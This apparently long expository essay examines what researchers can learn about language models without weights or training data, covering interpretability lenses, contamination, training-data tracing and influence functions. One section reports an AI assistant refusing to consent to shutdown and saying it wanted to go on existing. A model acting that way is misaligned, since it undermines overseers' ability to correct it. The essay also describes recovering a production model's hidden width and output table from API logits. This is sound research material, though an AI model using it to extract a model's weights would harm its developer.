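These changes left the meaning of a word largely intact. With *k* = 2, GPT-J gave "a" as the first letter of " hatred" but still defined the word correctly, and its definition did not get worse until *k* was about 20. So the directions affect how GPT-J answers, and they affect spelling more than meaning. But they can't be the whole mechanism, because on average MW and JB had to move a vector about four times as far to get a wrong first letter from GPT-J as from the smallest-angle method, and GPT-J still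 gave "c" as the first letter of " contact" even at *k* = 29.

All of these interventions required running GPT-J on vectors that no text could have produced. With GPT-3's embedding matrix alone, Watkins could have trained the same 26 probes and measured their accuracy, which would have shown whether a much larger model also stores first letters this way. He could not have found out whether GPT-3 uses that information, because that would require running the model on such vectors.

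### Reading the intermediate layers

To follow a prediction as it develops, a researcher needs the hidden states. The hidden state after layer *l* is a running total:

*h*ₗ = *h*₀ + (everything that layers 1 to *l* have added),

where *h*₀ is the token's row in the embedding matrix. The logit lens, which a writer called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), applies the unembedding matrix *U* to these intermediate totals. In its usual form it is

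*p*ₗ = softmax(norm(*h*ₗ) *U*),

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it uses *U* in the normal way. The rescaling has learned parameters of its own, but only a few thousand of them.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the lens to tasks in which models count the letters in a word, to find where in the model a wrong answer displaces the correct one. No study of the embedding matrix could locate that point, because even if a vector encodes a word's spelling perfectly, processing many layers later may still lead the model to give the wrong count.

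The lens relies on a concept having the same direction in an intermediate layer as at the output. This assumption is reasonable for late layers but poor for early ones, so *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses the lens only on a model's last ten layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Even a clear reading has the same weakness as a successful probe. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that a high score shows how a hidden state lines up with the model's vocabulary, but that only an intervention can establish whether later layers use it.

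Several newer lenses try to correct for the way directions change between layers. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the tuned lens, which learns one adjustment per layer (a matrix and a constant vector) so that the reading matches the model's final prediction. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) introduces a coda lens for a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. This lens passes the hidden state through the model's last two blocks before applying the unembedding matrix.

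The most prominent successor is the Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It measures what a hidden state tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose that one entry of *h*ₗ increases by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at that position and all later ones. A table of these effects, with a row for each entry that changes and a column for each entry it affects, is a Jacobian matrix. Anthropic's researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix *J*ₗ per layer, and then compute

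*p*ₗ = softmax(norm(*h*ₗ *J*ₗ) *U*).

If *J*ₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens again.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copying, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the sentence. In another, the model was about to name soccer as a sport, but it named rugby when the researchers swapped the soccer and rugby components of its hidden states. The second result is causal evidence, and obtaining it required the ability to change the running model's hidden states as well as read them.

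The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Its averaging also hides how the true effect differs from prompt to prompt, so *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict whether a model would produce a particular marker in its reply. The median result across four benchmarks was 0.717 with one way of scoring the words and 0.531 with another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

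Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on it. They can use the method on open-weight models, as *Silent Dissent* (2026) does with Qwen, Llama and Gemma. For Qwen and Llama, it uses ready-made lenses from Neuronpedia, a public website. Neuronpedia's Gemma lens came from the base model, so the paper fits a new one to the instruction-tuned version.

Fitting a Jacobian lens requires more access than the second row of the table allows, because the calculation works backwards through every layer above *l* and so needs all the weights. Once someone has fitted the lens, others can use it with only the *J*ₗ matrices, the unembedding matrix and the hidden states. For a model of GPT-J's dimensions, the *J*ₗ matrices would contain about 450 million numbers, more than twice as many as the embedding matrix. An outsider without all the weights could instead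 train a tuned lens, which requires only the hidden states, the unembedding matrix and the final predictions. But Anthropic's researchers found that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps, and they rated it below the plain logit lens for finding those steps.

### Vectors that belong to no token

A user of GPT-3's text interface could feed the model only 50,257 different vectors at each position, one for each token. *Mapping the semantic void* explores the rest of the embedding space in GPT-J. Watkins chose 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, put each one into the embedding table as if it were a token's vector, and asked GPT-J for a typical definition of it.

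At the centroid, GPT-J's definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". At a distance of about 1, where almost all the real tokens are, most definitions were still about group membership, and some were about power or states of being. The definitions varied most between about 5 and 10, well beyond the farthest real token at 1.31, and included small round objects, holes, animals and pieces of cloth. Past about 500, they were again about people in groups. Watkins thought this looked like a crude, layered ontology, but admitted that he had no idea what it meant.

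Watkins had also described the real tokens as lying where two spherical shells intersect. A reader showed that any random cloud of points in a high-dimensional space looks like a shell when measured from any point, and Watkins accepted this. That correction does not affect the definitions, but they are affected by another reader's comment that each layer rescales a vector before using it. Very distant points therefore differ only in direction, and a random direction may mean nothing to the model. Points very close to the centroid are almost identical to one another.

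Watkins later doubted this explanation after running a control he had at first left out. He asked for a typical definition of an empty pair of quotation marks, without inserting any vector, and the model answered "A person who is a member of a group." This result is consistent with the rescaling. Rescaling would explain why a point near the centroid or far from it gives the model little information, and the control shows how the model completes the sentence when it has none. If so, the answers about groups are a default rather than a discovery about the embedding space. The variety between 5 and 10 still needs an explanation. One reader guessed that vectors of that size are typical of concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "spotted salamander".

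These experiments are a fair test of Watkins's belief that he could make some progress with GPT-3's embeddings alone, because in *' petertodd''s last stand* he gave the semantic void as one of his reasons for wanting them. He already had some indirect evidence about GPT-3, because many of the answers it gave when he asked it to define the glitch tokens matched GPT-J's answers for invented vectors word for word. For example, GPT-3 defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a person outside the dominant culture and "inventoryQuantity" as a small, usually round ornament. He inferred that some glitch tokens must lie at unusual distances from GPT-3's centroid, as they do in GPT-J.

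Watkins could have checked this inference in a few minutes with the embedding matrix. In GPT-J, small objects became a common theme only at distances of about 2 or more, twice that of an ordinary token. If distance works the same way in GPT-3, "inventoryQuantity" should be far outside the main cloud of tokens. If it were at an ordinary distance, the inference would be doubtful. This check would be progress of the kind Watkins claimed, and it needs no other parameters.

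It would not have reproduced the experiment, though. Watkins had only a few dozen glitch tokens, all probably rare in training. GPT-3 might have given the default answer for a rare token wherever its embedding lay, so he could not have separated the effect of distance from the effect of rarity. Random points avoid this problem because no training text contains them, but GPT-3's interface accepted only text. He could not have fed GPT-3's vectors to GPT-J instead, because they have three times as many entries and GPT-J's layers were trained with different embeddings. After OpenAI withdrew the models in January 2024, Watkins could have compared the distances only with answers he had already saved.

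## Questions that need the training data

Even someone with all of GPT-3's weights could not have checked whether " newcom" came from stemmed text, because that required searching the training data for "newcom" and "volunte" as standalone words.

Researchers want training data to answer several questions about a model's output. Suppose a model correctly states that the Space Needle in Seattle dates from the 1962 World's Fair. They may want to know whether the model is reciting a sentence from its training data (memorisation). If the question came from a test, they need to know whether the test was also in the data (contamination). They may ask which documents led the model to give this answer (attribution), or whether it can date buildings in general or only famous ones that thousands of documents mention (generality). Searching the data helps a great deal with memorisation and contamination.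 Attribution also requires the model's weights, and generality can require a second training run.

### Memorisation

Outsiders can sometimes show that a model was trained on a text by getting the model to reproduce it. A long, distinctive passage reproduced word for word is strong evidence. But models cannot reproduce most of their training data, so researchers also use membership inference, which looks for signs of training in the probabilities a model assigns to a text. Those probabilities should be slightly higher if the model was trained on the text.

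To find out whether these tests work, researchers need a model whose training data they can search. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a fully open model, in *OLMo-Detect*. They took nine kinds of text from its training data, including web pages, code, academic papers and maths problems. For each kind, they collected about 217,000 tokens that the model had been trained on and about as many that it had not. They matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where they could, on quality and date. To check that the second group was new to the model, they searched OLMo 2's whole training corpus for every run of 13 tokens in each text, and rejected any text with 20 per cent or more of its runs in the corpus. The average for the texts they kept was 5.31 per cent, so even when all the data is available, whether a model has seen a text is partly a matter of degree. A simple classifier that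 used only the words, and not OLMo, could not tell the two groups apart.

Shi and colleagues then tried 18 membership tests. The best had an AUC of 0.68, which means that given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test ranks the training text higher 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Zlib, which tied for best, is among the simplest tests. It compares the probability the model gives a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Its AUC rose from 0.63 on the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.72 on the largest. The tests did much better on curated maths problems than on other text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the training and outside texts, scores moved by up to 0.42, so a membership test can score very well or very badly for reasons unrelated to training.

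Nobody outside the company could do this experiment on a closed model. If the interface returned the right probabilities, outsiders could calculate the scores, but they could not check the scores' accuracy, because they would have no comparable texts that they knew to be absent from the training data. Texts written after the model's release are certainly absent, but they differ from older texts in date and vocabulary, and that kind of mismatch made the test results on OLMo misleading. Premise 1 therefore holds well for an ordinary web page, because anyone with the data can search for the page, while the best available test without the data is wrong about a third of the time.

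### Contamination

A test score means little if the model trained on the test questions. Michaelov and colleagues point out that open weights do not solve this problem, because an unknown overlap between training data and test questions can distort results on any model.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, was until recently the standard test of programming ability. The model gets a description of a problem and the code before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It gave two reasons, contamination and faulty marking. Of 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed, 59.4 per cent had serious defects, mostly in the form of tests that reject correct solutions.

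OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. The parameter appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning, which correctly placed it around Django 4.1.

The company then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the reference fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details from the model it was questioning. A judge model graded the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three questioned models reproduced parts of some fixes or descriptions.

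The examples OpenAI printed vary in strength as evidence that the models had seen the solutions. Gemini was given little more than a problem's ID and returned the path of the right file, the old and new code, and the line numbers, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the solution. GPT-5.2 was told that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and it answered with a fix that returns early if the username or password is missing. A good programmer could have guessed most of that from the hint. Claude quoted a comment and the code beneath it word for word, but the reference fix deletes those lines. They were in the project before the fix, and every model tested on SWE-bench is given that version of the code. The quotation is good evidence that Claude had learned from the project's code, but much weaker evidence that it had seen the solution.

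An outsider could have done nearly all of this. The reference fixes are public, anyone could pay to use the three models, and OpenAI published the prompts behind its examples. OpenAI did not report searching its own training data. A search could have shown how many of the 500 problems were in the data, and whether they came from copies of the benchmark or from the projects' ordinary GitHub pages.

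So outsiders can show contamination without the data, but they can't rule it out. A model that fails to recite a fix may still have learned from it. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, partly because no model had reproduced a complete fix from it. That is encouraging, though it falls short of what a search would establish. (The replacement has had other troubles: OpenAI later estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken.)

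Researchers can search the training data of a fully open model, but the search may be incomplete. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of OLMo and other models, judged it feasible to check its test items against the post-training data, which came to 437,000 filtered samples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3. The pre-training data was much larger, and the study dismissed some of its sources based on document type alone.

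### Searching the data for the model's words

The most direct way to look for the origin of an answer is to find its words in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a public tool that does this for OLMo models. The largest model it covers learned from 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes an answer and works through five steps:

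1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the data and could not be longer without losing the match. No stretch may run on past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long stretches and unusual words.
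3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the answer, using BM25, a standard search formula.

Reading through trillions of tokens for each answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace finds the stretches with a suffix array. This works like copying out the training data from every token to the end and sorting the copies alphabetically, although the real index stores only the order of the starting positions. Sorting puts passages that begin with the same words next to each other. To look up the part of an answer that begins "The space needle", the program finds where it would fit in the list by repeatedly halving the range to search, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. It then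 compares that part of the answer with the two neighbouring entries, one of which is certain to share the longest run of opening words found anywhere in the data. The program does this for every starting point in the answer at once. The search took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors.

A provider could use the same method on a closed model, since it requires only the training data and the answer. But Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that the matching documents caused the answer, or even that they support it. OLMoTrace found OLMo's sentence about the Space Needle in at least ten documents, and the model might have written the same sentence if any one of them had been missing. Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did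 much worse than another method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name breaks the match.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training. Text search does not address that question at all. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, begin with the ideal case, in which training finds the parameters θ* that give the lowest average loss on *N* documents. The loss *L*(*z*, θ) measures how badly the model predicts document *z*. Now add an extra copy of document *z*ₘ to the average, with a small weight ε. The best parameters shift, and the rate at which they start to shift is

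dθ*/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, θ*).

The gradient ∇*L* lists how the loss on *z*ₘ changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ*. If the loss curves gently in some direction, the rest of the data constrains the parameters only weakly in that direction, so one document can move them a long way.

Let *f* be whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer. The influence of the document on *f* is

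*I*(*z*ₘ) = −∇*f*(θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, θ*).

A document has a large positive influence if the parameter changes that would make it easier to predict would also make the answer more likely, after allowing for the curvature of the loss. Multiplying the influence by 1/*N* gives the estimated effect of adding one copy of the document, and multiplying by −1/*N* gives the estimated effect of removing one.

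For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts that every number in a list equals θ, with a loss of ½(θ − *z*)² for each number *z*. The best θ is the average of the list, and *H* is 1. If 99 numbers average 4, the formula predicts that adding a 12 will raise θ by (12 − 4)/99, or 0.081. The actual rise is 0.080.

For a language model, *H* is too large to use directly because it has a row and a column for every parameter. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion parameters, so its *H* would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They used an approximation that treats each layer separately and builds its block of *H* from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 281 trillion entries with about 34 million, plus some corrections. They applied it only to the small networks inside the layers, not to the attention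 steps.

The other large computation is the gradient of every training document. Grosse and colleagues could compute gradients for only a fraction of their corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) covered a whole corpus of 365 million passages for a model with 8 billion parameters. Each gradient was compressed to 65,536 numbers, which could be stored and reused for every later question. The compressed gradients still total about 24 trillion numbers, and computing them requires the weights as well as the data.

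The theory also assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss, but language model developers rarely try to reach it. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat their results as estimates of a more local effect, near the model's final parameters, and leave open how well these estimates reflect training as a whole.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by retraining. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property from a corpus, then trained one small model on the full corpus and another on what was left. The removed sentences must have mattered for the test items that only the first model got right, so they checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences near the top for these items. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set.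 For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent in their largest model, while a plain BM25 word search reached 100 per cent. For facts, influence functions reached 35 per cent on one corpus and 26 per cent on another.

Some of the apparent misses were reasonable. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". In the model that learned from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap at a larger scale. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but a further training step on the passages their own method chose raised the probability of the right answer more than one on BM25's. The document that states a fact may not be the one the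 model learned it from, so OLMoTrace's matches should be treated with caution as well.

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used influence functions to trace a behaviour of the company's own models to passages in the training data. An AI assistant, asked to consent to being shut down, had refused and said it wanted to go on existing. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The second most influential was about a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the answer. The researchers took this and similar cases as evidence that such role-play is imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

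Outsiders can confirm that the scene with Hal exists in a novel, but they cannot check whether it was in the training data, recalculate its score, or search the part of the corpus that Anthropic's researchers skipped. The study itself also has a gap, because the refusal came from a model with assistant training and the calculation covered only models without it.

OpenAI's explanation of `edit_only` is a more recent example of a company linking its model's behaviour to training. OpenAI concluded from the model's written reasoning that GPT-5.2 knew about Django's release notes. An outsider can check that Django added the parameter in version 4.1, but not whether GPT-5.2 learned about it from those notes or from somewhere else. In both cases the company could have let readers test the claim by releasing only the relevant passages and a record of how often they appeared in its corpus. That would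 confirm that the model saw them, but testing whether they caused the behaviour would also require the weights or a retrained model.

### General skill or frequent examples

OLMoTrace found that one step in OLMo's solution to a competition maths problem, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in the model's post-training data. OLMo may still be able to do such calculations in general. To find out, a researcher could search the data to find similar calculations it doesn't contain, then test the model on those. For arithmetic, outsiders can test a closed model almost as well by using numbers so long that nobody is likely to have written them down. Facts are harder to test this way because researchers can't make up new true ones.

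A less demanding approach is to count relevant training documents. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models answer factual questions more accurately when more training documents mention both of the things that the fact connects. Checking this on a closed model would require its training data and ordinary paid access, but not its weights, so it is one of the clearest examples of a question that outside researchers could study if the developer released only the data. The result would be a correlation, though, and models may find well-known facts easier for other reasons.

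Retraining a model on altered text gives better evidence. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed training sentences with words like "anymore", which normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"), their largest model's accuracy on such sentences dropped from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. That skill evidently depended on examples of the same kind, but models may learn other skills without them. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. They found that the model coped with such phrases anyway, apparently by learning from related ones.

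The results for facts were less clear. For each fact that the Wikipedia model had learned, Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences mentioning both of the things it connects, and often those mentioning only one. Accuracy on the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The retrained model lost 261 facts but must have gained about 160 others. Part of the reason is that the test is multiple choice. A model trained without sentences about Warsaw is less likely to pick it as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to pick Prague. The model may also have guessed some of the surviving facts from related information.

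These were small models that learned from at most 5.6 billion tokens, and each was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the results. Retraining even models of modest size takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours to check influence estimates on grammar this way. Outsiders would need the full training data to run this experiment on a leading commercial model, but even with it they could not afford the retraining, and the company itself would have little reason to do it.

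### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Neither law requires developers to publish the data itself. A researcher might learn from a summary that a developer used Reddit, but not whether the posts of the people who counted upwards together were filtered out. Researchers also can't use a summary to check whether the data contained a particular test question or to calculate a document's influence on the model.

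Voluntary disclosure is not making up for the missing training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford researchers, scores companies on what they reveal about their models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) notes that the index's 2025 edition found that transparency had declined again and that gaps on data persisted. Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the index's requirements, all about pre-training, to 41 releases with public weights. The 27 releases that offered little beyond weights met an average of 5.19 requirements, and none met more than 10. The 14 that also gave substantial access to training code and data met an average of 16.07.

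| Requirement | Open-weight releases meeting it (of 27) | Fully open releases meeting it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Mix of languages | 2 | 0 |
| Mix of domains | 0 | 3 |
| What others need to replicate the data | 0 | 14 |
| Training code | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |

The groups differ partly because Islam and Zaman used access to code and data to sort the releases. Where a fully open model has a zero, outsiders may still be able to find the missing information. Anyone with OLMo's data can work out its mix of languages or search it for a test, even if the developers didn't publish the result. This can't be done with only the weights of a typical open-weight model, so for questions about data, its users are in much the same position as customers of a closed model.

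Newer releases do not reliably disclose more. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases, and the later one scored lower on disclosure in 11 pairs and higher in 6. The score for DeepSeek's models fell from 6 to 3. Meta listed the sources of the first Llama model's training data and the share from each. For Llama 3.1, it explained in some detail how it had cleaned the data but did not give a comparable list of sources.

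## What outsiders can work out without a release

In 2024, researchers used the probabilities that OpenAI's models returned to compute most of the contents of two models' output embedding tables. Premise 2, that outsiders cannot reconstruct a model's embeddings or training data from what the company lets them see, was therefore partly false for embeddings until OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterward. OpenAI's strongest models now return no probabilities.

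### What the interfaces return

Programmers use OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that accepts requests from other software. It returns text and, for some models, log-probabilities for the generated tokens and for a few of the most likely tokens at each position. When OpenAI published its guide *Using logprobs* in December 2023, the API showed at most five of these likely tokens per position. The limit later rose to 20, out of a vocabulary that now has about 200,000 tokens. Programmers can also set a logit bias, which OpenAI describes as a number from −100 to 100 that the system adds to a chosen token's logit before it picks the next token.

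OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, warns that support for these settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they return only text. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, and apparently still return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. OpenAI gives no reason for the restriction.

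A researcher can still estimate a probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If a word has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it should appear about ten times in 10,000 runs, give or take three. Testing whether a model prefers a sweater filled with leaves to one filled with water can therefore take many runs. With a reasoning model, the intermediate steps vary from run to run and each version leads to its own probabilities for the answer, so the counts estimate an average across those versions.

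### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published a set of figures that only someone with access to such probabilities could compute. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by log-perplexity, and gave the scores of OpenAI's own base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the test text, the tester averages the negative logarithms:

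*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁),

where *t*ᵢ is the *i*th of *n* tokens. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Undoing the logarithm makes these numbers easier to picture. The typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for the later model.

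The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, so most outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Microsoft could, because OpenAI gave it permission. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Microsoft's score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which Microsoft says is directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. The comparison fails without a shared tokenizer. If two models have the same total loss on a text but one splits it into 10 per cent fewer tokens, that model's average loss per token will be 11 per cent higher. thezvi also suggests that OpenAI's own chart may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

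Mint's *Explained* lists other limits that Pachocki acknowledged. Written reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. The lowest possible perplexity is also unknown, because nobody knows how much of the text is unpredictable in principle.

These figures help outsiders follow the progress of OpenAI's pre-training, but they hardly affect premise 2. A log-perplexity of 0.76 is an average over an entire test, and countless different embedding matrices are compatible with it. Outsiders also learn almost nothing from it about the training data, beyond OpenAI's assurance that this code was not included.

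Outsiders could once have made the same kind of measurement on any text. OpenAI's API used to return log-probabilities for the customer's own text as well as for the model's reply, but the company removed that option in 2023, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) mention in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The membership tests that Shi and colleagues tried on OLMo need log-probabilities for the text being tested, so nobody can run them in their usual form on a model that returns log-probabilities only for its own output. For training data, premise 2 is therefore stronger now than when GPT-3 was in service.

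### Recovering the output table

Carlini and colleagues showed that logits contain a great deal of information about the table that produces them. Let *W* be the unembedding matrix turned on its side, so that it has one row for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the *d* entries in a hidden state. If *h* is the last hidden state, written as a column, the logits are

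*u* = *Wh*.

The list *u* has *V* entries, usually tens of thousands, but all of them are computed from the *d* numbers in *h*. In a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two, every *u* would lie on the same plane in three-dimensional space, whatever text the model reads. In a real model, the logit vectors likewise lie in a *d*-dimensional subspace of the full *V*-dimensional space.

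If the columns of a matrix *Q* are *n* logit vectors, and the columns of *H* are the hidden states that produced them, then *Q* = *WH*. The rank of *Q*, the number of independent directions among its columns, can't be greater than the model's hidden width *d*. If *n* is at least *d* and the texts are varied enough, the rank is almost certain to equal *d*. Anyone with enough complete logit vectors can therefore find the hidden width by computing the rank of *Q*.

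Computers round the numbers they store, which adds many tiny spurious directions. Carlini and colleagues handled this by ranking the directions by size and looking for a sudden drop. They first tried this on open models, whose widths they could look up. Pythia-1.4B has a width of 2,048, and they measured 2,047, give or take 1. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, but they measured 757 and found that the model in effect uses only that many dimensions.

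With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then measured the widths of five of its closed models. Ada and babbage, two of the smaller GPT-3 models, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and babbage-002 had a width of 1,536. The other two were versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI confirmed that all five measurements were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths. A model's width gives only a rough idea of its total number of parameters, because the number of layers also matters.

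The same logit vectors also reveal most of *W*. The columns of *Q* are combinations of the columns of *W*, so the researchers could compute a table with *d* columns that span the same space. Any such table equals *WG* for some invertible *d* × *d* matrix *G*. They did this for ada and babbage for under $20 in total. They estimated that doing the same for one of the GPT-3.5 models would cost about $2,000, but did not try. They deleted the data from the models they had extracted.

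The logits alone can't reveal what *G* is, because

(*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*) = *Wh*.

A model with the output table *WG* and the final hidden state *G*⁻¹*h* would give the same logits as the real one. When Carlini and colleagues checked their tables, they used the real *W* to work out the best *G*, and the remaining error was below 0.0007. An outsider without the real *W* can't make that correction.

For ada, *W* has about 51 million entries and *G* has about 1 million, so by that count an outsider who knows *WG* is missing only about 2 per cent of the information in the table. Some questions can't be answered without the missing part, though it doesn't matter for others.

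### What can be learned from the distorted table

The row of *W* for token *k* is *w*ₖ, and an outsider sees *w*ₖ*G* instead. A linear probe gives the token the score *w*ₖ*p* + *b*, where *p* is the column of the probe's weights. Replace *p* with *G*⁻¹*p*, and the score is

(*w*ₖ*G*)(*G*⁻¹*p*) + *b* = *w*ₖ*p* + *b*.

Every token gets the same score as before. If a flat boundary separates the tokens that begin with S from the rest in the real table, then some flat boundary also separates them in the distorted table. An outsider could therefore train 26 first-letter probes on *WG*, as MW and JB did on GPT-J's embeddings, to test whether the letters are separable. Their smallest-angle method would not work, because *G* can change every angle.

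| Question about the tokens' output vectors | Does *WG* answer it? | Would it if *G* were orthogonal? |
|---|---|---|
| How many dimensions do they have? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a linear probe separate two groups of tokens? | Yes | Yes |
| Is one token's vector a weighted average of others? | Yes | Yes |
| How long is a vector? | No | Yes |
| How far is a token from the centroid? | No | Yes |
| What is the angle between two vectors? | No | Yes |

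An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves lengths, distances and angles. Carlini and colleagues proved that it is possible in principle to narrow *G* down to an orthogonal matrix, but they have no efficient way to do it. They also proved that nobody can recover *W* exactly from a standard transformer's logits.

*G* can change distances enough to alter which token is closest to the centroid. In the invented vocabulary of five tokens, where "qzx" is the closest, suppose that *G* turns each vector (*a*, *b*) into (*a* − 3*b*, *b*). The distance from "qzx" to the centroid grows from 1 to 3.16, and the distance from "cat" shrinks from 3.16 to 1. A researcher looking for the token nearest the centroid would then pick "cat" instead of "qzx".

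How much a particular *G* can distort relative distances depends on how unevenly it stretches space. If it stretches some directions up to ten times as much as others, it can change the ratio between two distances by at most a factor of ten. In GPT-J's embedding matrix, the average token is 16 times as far from the centroid as " SolidGoldMagikarp" is, so it would still be farther away after such a stretch. But the outsider doesn't know *G*, so can't tell whether the stretch is tenfold or a thousandfold.

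There is a way round part of this problem. Statisticians often measure distance relative to how widely the data spreads in each direction, which gives the Mahalanobis distance:

*m*ₖ² = (*w*ₖ − *c*) *S*⁻¹ (*w*ₖ − *c*)ᵀ.

Here *c* is the centroid of the output vectors and *S* is their covariance matrix, which measures their spread. In the distorted table, *w*ₖ − *c* becomes (*w*ₖ − *c*)*G* and *S* becomes *G*ᵀ*SG*. The *G*s cancel, so *m*ₖ is the same in both tables. In the example, "qzx" scores 0.49 and the other four tokens score at least 1.29, before and after the distortion. An outsider could therefore look for tokens with an unusually low *m*ₖ. It is uncertain whether these would be the under-trained ones, because Land and Bartolo's indicators for under-trained tokens are a length and an angle, and an outsider can't recover either from *WG*.

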